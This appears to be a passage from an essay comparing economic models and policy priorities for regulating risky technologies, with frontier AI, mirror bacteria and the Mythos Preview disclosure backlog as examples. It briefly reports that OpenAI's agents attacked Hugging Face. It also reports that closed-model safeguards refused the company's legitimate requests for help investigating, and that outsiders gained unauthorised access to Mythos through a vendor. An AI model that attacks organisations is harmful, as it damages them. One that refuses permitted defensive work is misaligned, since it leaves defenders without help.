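In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. People learn just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes them more confident that there won't be one.

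If the damage would outweigh what the new technology produces, a sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is its total loss if it were stuck. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one-half, so a sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of L. Under their updating formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40, so sectors with more to lose can gradually switch too.

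In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path of adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. They explain that adoption should be slower when growth is faster because faster growth makes the eventual damage larger, and makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the enormous benefits still to come. Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, as when a social media platform profits from disinformation that harms democracy.

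The case for delaying a better technology longer depends heavily on the damage never ending. In a sector that can't switch back, the damage continues for ever and grows along with the technology. At the example's 4% discount rate, this damage is worth about 71 times its present yearly amount if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, but 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. If people found a remedy after 30 years, the multiples would be only about 24 and 29. Acemoglu and Lensman also find the reverse result for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, which should adopt sooner if the technology improves faster.

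*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) disputes the assumption that people learn by waiting. If they can discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing from a delay. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if that period reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then stop, the second period is worth 0.7 on average, so the trial is worthwhile.

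Gans compares the best rate of early adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. In the table, an optimist is a regulator who already expects AI to do more good than harm.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

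Both kinds of learning are realistic for AI. Laboratory study has limits, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge. A regulator can learn from use that an AI tutor makes pupils lazy and then take it out of schools, but nobody should want to learn that way whether a model can help someone start a pandemic.

Koh and Sanguanmoo put both kinds of learning in one model. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. In their model, this gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. It's also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This helps Suleyman's argument because it shows that a control can work well even when the regulator knows less than the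 company. But to set the cap, the regulator has to compare benefits and harms itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

They also think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

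The policies economists derive from these models all need analysis as well as control. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it's safe, so the regulator has to know roughly which sectors those are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm or test it in a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The regulator in these models already has the power to impose such rules, so the models can show that slowing a technology is worthwhile, but not whether a government should spend its next million on getting that power or on deciding how to use it.

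### When control deserves the next unit of effort

Control has the best claim to the next million, or the next year of an expert's time, under four conditions:

- The technology would spread quickly and nobody could recall it. Fast spread means that controls have to be ready before the careful analysis is. If the government in the release example could withdraw a harmful technology after it had done damage of less than 5, releasing it and watching would be better than holding it back.
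- People already agree that the harm would be catastrophic. They then know most of what they need to decide, and more analysis would change little. With a 95% chance of harm, release would be worth −28 and a ban 0, and further study would no longer be worth its cost of 1.
- Existing control is weak, so that good decisions usually fail to take effect.
- Restriction is cheap, both to enforce and in the benefits people give up. In the release example, holding the technology back stops being worthwhile if it costs more than 6.

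The conditions can compensate for one another. For example, a larger expected harm justifies a more burdensome restriction, and a very light restriction may be worth having even against a fairly unlikely harm.

Further effort should go to better analysis or criticism rather than control when the technology spreads slowly or can be withdrawn, when people don't know or don't agree what harm it does, when officials already have enough power to act, or when restriction would sacrifice a lot. CFCs were such a case before the 1974 warning about the ozone layer.

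Mirror bacteria meet most of the conditions for control, but nobody can make them yet, so there is also time for more analysis. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions. Nobody can recall an open-weight model and existing controls are weak, but experts disagree about how much harm to expect, and restricting a general-purpose technology could be very expensive. The conditions are easier to apply to parts of the problem. Almost everyone agrees that an AI model shouldn't help amateurs make biological weapons, and Anthropic found the cost of its filters reasonable, so improving filters is a good use of additional effort. It's much harder to say the same of a cap on all large training runs.

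### What the models leave out

In both models, more control changes only how reliably a decision takes effect, but in practice it may also change who decides. Suppose a government gives one agency sweeping powers, and c doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Because the agency no longer has to listen to critics, its decisions become half as good, so q falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the value stays at 0.12. If the agency uses its powers against the government's opponents, the value becomes negative.

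The models also use the same q for everyone. A ban on a surveillance technology may be a great improvement for the people under surveillance and a loss for the police, and the formula doesn't determine whose estimate to use. The probabilities in the release example are just as hard to agree on, but a government doesn't need an exact figure. At any chance of harm between about 3% and 90%, delay and study are better than releasing the technology now or banning it for good.

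Controlling a technology and judging it also take partly different skills. A moral philosopher, for example, probably isn't trained to inspect chips. A society can therefore often work on both at the same time without taking much effort away from either. People who divide up a budget, such as legislators and the heads of research foundations, face the sharpest choice between the two.

Finally, multiplying c by q gives an argument credit only for the decision it affects now. Someone who condemns a weapon that nobody can yet control scores zero, even though they may be right and people may remember the argument when it becomes possible to act.

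## Other orders of priority

Most people who would order priorities differently from Suleyman still want some control over technology. They disagree about what to work on first, and often about what controls should target. For example, a government that expects a dangerous AI model to spread anyway may prevent more harm by repairing hospital computers than by guarding the model.

### Resilience first

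Narayanan and Kapoor give priority to resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and repair harm from a technology that has already spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. But in their May 2026 essay, also for the Knight Institute, they acknowledge that a hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

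They want governments to do four kinds of work:

- protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press
- build up expertise in government and pay for research on AI's risks
- set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help software developers find flaws before attackers do
- encourage competition, open models and a variety of regulators

They admit that open models and competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would promote these cautiously and be ready to change course. They think the rest of the list would help no matter what AI turns out to be. This matters to them because they don't trust any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. There is no record of similar events, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

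Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a thief copies a model's parameters, or a researcher finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that has relied on keeping models scarce has few other defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that trying to keep models from bad actors may take money and political attention away from improving computer security.

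Several weak barriers can be better than one strong one. A single barrier that stops 90% of attacks lets 10% through. Four barriers that each stop only half let through 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, provided they fail independently. If the same attacks get past all four, half still succeed, as they would with just one of these barriers.

Even a 6% success rate may be far too high. A country can recover if six attacks in a hundred succeed and each shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, but not if each starts a pandemic. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. AI could create this risk just by making pathogens easier to design, without acting on its own.

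Defences begun after an attack may come too late. Vaccine developers hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus. If infections doubled every three days with nothing to slow them, one case could in theory become about 11 billion in that time, which is more than the world's population. If they doubled every six days, it would become about 100,000. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other or become immune, but defences already in place, such as clean indoor air and stocks of masks, could still prevent many infections before a vaccine is ready.

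Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions from an AI model. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI. The forum post concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience may hold despite its criticism.

This is a good reply, but screening DNA orders is also a control at a chokepoint, which Suleyman's definition of containment easily covers. Here Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him more about what to control access to than about whether to control it. They prefer to act as close as possible to the point where the harm would occur, but that won't always be enough. If mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the scientists who warned about them fear, the only reliable defence is not to make them.

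Resilience is also politically harder to achieve than restriction. A government can restrict a model with one order to a few companies, but protecting a country's hospitals and power stations takes legislation, money and the cooperation of thousands of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps explain why American governments have neglected resilience. They want government to get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible advice, but developers may release the next few AI models before government improves.

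### Delaying spread to gain time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wants to use a short delay to build defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI may soon help terrorists and that one attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks a permanent ban on the technology's spread would fail and threaten people's freedom. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more people every year and would still miss more of them.

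Toner calls the time available for defence an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast.

The strategy works if defenders can build the necessary defences within this buffer. Governments and companies can lengthen it by postponing wide availability or by forecasting the danger sooner. A laboratory that recognises a threat three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as it would by delaying release for three months, but without depriving anyone of the technology.

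Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, allows a rough test. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. It shared the model with selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Just Security reports that these were 11 founding partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations.

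The length of this buffer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic estimated others would have similar capabilities in six to 18 months.

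The timeline below adds these lags to the April announcement. The counts cover flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers. Openwall (2026) preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

| Date | Months since announcement | Event or projection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 0 | Defenders get access to Mythos Preview |
| 22 May 2026 | 1.5 | 1,596 flaws reported, 97 known fixes |
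| 7 August 2026 | 4 | Similar open model, at AISI's shortest lag |
| 2 November 2026 | 6.9 | 5,087 flaws reported, 629 known fixes |
| 7 November 2026 | 7 | Similar open model, at AISI's longest lag |
| 7 October 2027 | 18 | Similar model elsewhere, at Anthropic's longest estimate |

The projected dates are uncertain because AISI warns that its results don't predict when open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. But finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Between May and November, Anthropic reported nearly 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 fixes a week. The number of flaws without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

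Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without Anthropic knowing, and some reports may be false alarms. But a fix protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies checking and patching as the new limit on progress. Several maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly, according to Aspen Digital. The most useful addition to this buffer may therefore have been many more programmers to write fixes than open-source projects usually have.

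Buffers can also fail to contain a capability. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the capability itself spread within weeks, citing two security firms that got comparable results from older open models. Aspen Digital treats one of these results as a company's claim about some codebases, so that result doesn't show that any attacker could have done the same.

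Lawfare notes that the delay also postpones benefits and makes a developer's claims harder to check. CEPS (2026) asks who counts as a defender. Hugging Face faced this question when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The safeguards on closed models, which were meant to protect defenders, blocked the company's requests for help investigating the attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

One objection to Toner is that the buffer may be too short. War on the Rocks predicts that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI won't close the gap between attack and defence. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system was working. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight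 Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has them.

Toner is pessimistic about our chances if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together, and she doesn't claim that the strategy would work against an AI system trying to take over. But a buffer can help even if it's too short for every repair, because each of the 629 fixes removed a flaw that an attacker with a similar model might have found.

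Narayanan and Kapoor accept short delays too. They consider testing before release a fairly mild intervention that can give defenders time. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government for up to 30 days before release. That period is useful for spotting a danger, but very short compared with a four-year backlog.

### Protective technologies first

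Adaptation buffers help only if a defence is available or people can develop one in time. In 2002, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, including Sandberg and Dafoe, developed it into a principle for funders and regulators.

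Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies, such as locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off nuclear weapons, make a risky technology less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the risky technology itself. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of a coal-fired power station, do the same job with less risk.

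Suppose that a cheap method of making dangerous viruses will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in 14 years. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% in each unprotected year, the chance over the four-year gap is about 19%. Speeding up the defence by two years lowers this to about 10%, and so does delaying the method by two years. The approach's main advantage over Suleyman's is that a research funder can reduce the risk by paying for a defence, even if it has no power to stop the people working on the viruses.

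Far-UVC lamps are a promising example. They emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which damages microbes but hardly reaches living cells in human skin. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber whose air changed three times an hour. Five lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by more than 98%, the equivalent of 184 further air changes an hour. The lamps should work on engineered germs as well as natural ones, and would be hard to turn into a weapon. But offices have furniture and people moving about, and the lamps produce a little ozone, so researchers still need to study them in ordinary buildings.

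Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in November 2023. He wanted an alternative both to speeding up all technology and to giving a central authority the power to slow it down. He therefore prefers defences that people can use without trusting one government or company. An air filter meets this test better than a surveillance network, even if both would help against a pandemic.

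Protective technologies are often hard to identify, as the dispute over gain-of-function research showed. Mythos Preview finds the same flaws whether its user wants to fix or exploit them. The Collingridge dilemma adds to the difficulty, since people must choose what to speed up before they know how others will use it.

Sandbrink and colleagues answer that people can sometimes identify the effects early, and that the principle can still help when they can't. For example, governments subsidised wind and solar power long after coal had become widespread, and the subsidies were still worthwhile. This reply is convincing for harms that build up slowly, but weak for a technology whose first serious accident might leave no chance to recover.

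In January 2025, Buterin wrote that defensive technology might not be ready if superintelligent AI came soon. He preferred to begin with legal liability, but he also described a stronger fallback that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if they received weekly permission from several international bodies. Manufacturers would have to build this control into the chips long before anyone needed it. So even a leading advocate of defence over central control sees a case for having some control ready in advance, at least for this emergency.

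### Aims and controls together

Funders who choose protective technologies still have to decide what is worth protecting and whose opinion counts. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten tried to build such questions into research itself in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Anticipation:** researchers ask what else might happen, without claiming to predict it.
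- **Reflexivity:** researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and interests.
- **Inclusion:** members of the public and other outsiders help to discuss a project's purposes.
- **Responsiveness:** the people in charge change or stop a project because of what they learn.

Responsiveness requires control, since somebody must be able to change the project. The other dimensions help them decide how to change it. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten therefore see no need to finish controlling a technology before starting to judge it, or the reverse.

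British research councils used this approach on SPICE, a project that studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The engineers wanted to test part of the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water would not have affected the climate, but the test was a step towards a technology that might, so the councils made it conditional on an independent review.

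The reviewers met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. They were satisfied that the team had dealt with the safety risks and would comply with regulations. They wanted more work on how the team explained the project, what its future uses and effects might be, and what the public thought. The councils postponed the test that September, while environmental groups campaigned against it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test, though the laboratory and computer studies continued. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering and a patent application that people connected with the project had made for similar technology.

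A narrow benefit-harm analysis would probably have approved the balloon test, since spraying a little water is harmless. In its wider review, the panel asked the more important question of what the test was for. The case isn't independent proof that the framework works, because Macnaghten chaired the panel. We also can't tell how much the review contributed to the cancellation, compared with the campaign and the patent dispute.

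The councils could delay the test because they were paying for it, but they couldn't have delayed a privately funded one. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government's permission. Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments in January 2023, after the balloons had gone up. Supporters of responsible innovation can rightly reply that no review process could have stopped Make Sunsets by itself, and that public discussion helps a government decide what to ban.

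### Survival first, values later

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a much longer sequence in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which people never recover or a permanent dystopia. He put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

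People would then begin a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before trying to bring it about. Ord defends this order by arguing that survivors can correct their moral mistakes, whereas an extinct species can't. This applies the case for preserving options to the whole human future. People also don't have to agree about the ideal society before they try to avoid extinction.

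Ord's order of priority looks like Suleyman's on a much larger scale, but Ord reaches it through ethics, as Jonas did. He puts survival first because he has already judged that the future could be extremely valuable. He leaves most moral questions for later because humanity would have time to answer them, not because discussing them now is useless.

William MacAskill, another philosopher and a longtime collaborator of Ord's, disputes the emphasis on survival in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by Forethought in 2025. He argues that improving the future may matter at least as much as securing it. His basic formula multiplies two quantities:

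value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive.

Suppose the chance of surviving is 80%, but the future that follows would on average achieve only 10% of its possible value. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, and raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect. On these numbers, improving the future could add far more expected value than making survival more likely.

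MacAskill also doubts that people can leave these questions until later. Whoever controls the first very powerful AI systems may influence what all later systems value. Early laws may settle who owns resources in space, or whether AI systems with feelings have rights. If these decisions become permanent, the long reflection may never happen, or may come when little is left to decide.

Ord has a partial answer, because his definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanently terrible future. Existential security therefore includes protecting humanity's ability to change its mind. But MacAskill is also concerned about futures that are merely mediocre, and people need some idea of what a good future is to notice that they are settling for a poor one. Part of the ethical work therefore has to happen during Ord's first stage.

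MacAskill's formula doesn't settle the priority either, because it measures only how much there is to gain. A funder also needs to know how much another million pounds would achieve. People have a reasonable idea of how to make a pandemic less likely, but much less idea of how to raise the value of the far future by 2.5 percentage points, and they disagree about what would count as an improvement. An attempt to improve the future could even make the wrong values permanent. Some of MacAskill's proposals avoid this problem by keeping decisions open, for example by preventing any small group from seizing power. Ord could support those without changing his order of priority.

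### Freedom to innovate first

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow people to experiment with new technologies by default. He would require anyone who wants to restrict an invention to show that it will cause serious harm. Without such proof, he thinks society should deal with problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, education and social pressure.

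Thierer's main example is the commercial internet. In the 1990s American entrepreneurs didn't need a licence to open an online shop or start a search engine, and officials could not have predicted which ideas would succeed. He thinks a government that plans for the worst case will prevent many of the best outcomes. People also learn to cope with a technology by using it, which is close to Gans's argument that people may learn nothing from a delay.

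Lawsuits work badly when a company can do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a firm with £50 million in assets launches a product that will earn it £2 million but has a 1% chance of causing £10 billion of harm. The expected harm is £100 million, but the firm can lose at most £50 million, so its expected loss is £0.5 million and the launch looks profitable. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but then an insurer could block the launch by refusing cover, much as a government could by refusing a licence. Money also can't compensate people who have died in a pandemic.

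Thierer makes an exception for harms that are very likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. That covers a homemade nuclear bomb, but many of the hardest cases don't meet every condition. Mirror bacteria could cause catastrophic, irreversible harm, but they are at least ten years away and nobody knows how likely they are to escape. Proof may come too late to prevent the harm, but relaxing the conditions would mean comparing benefits and harms before release, as a regulator would.

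His default is much more attractive for ordinary inventions, where mistakes are small and reversible. This is consistent with the model of holding a technology back for study, in which delay was a waste when the chance of serious harm was below about 3%. Most new apps and kitchen gadgets are surely below that threshold.

These approaches differ partly because they make different assumptions about spread:

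| What comes first | What it assumes about spread | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Nobody can stop it for long | Harm moves faster than defence, or nobody installs the defences |
| Time to adapt | People can delay it for months or years | Repairs take longer than the delay |
| Protective technologies | People can change the order of arrival | The same technology protects and attacks, or the danger arrives first |
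| Aims and controls together | Funders or regulators can stop a project early | Someone with other money goes ahead |
| Survival, then values | People can hold back the worst technologies while they reflect | Early decisions become permanent |
| Freedom to innovate | It mostly does good, and people can repair the harm | The harm is irreversible, or too large for anyone to pay for |
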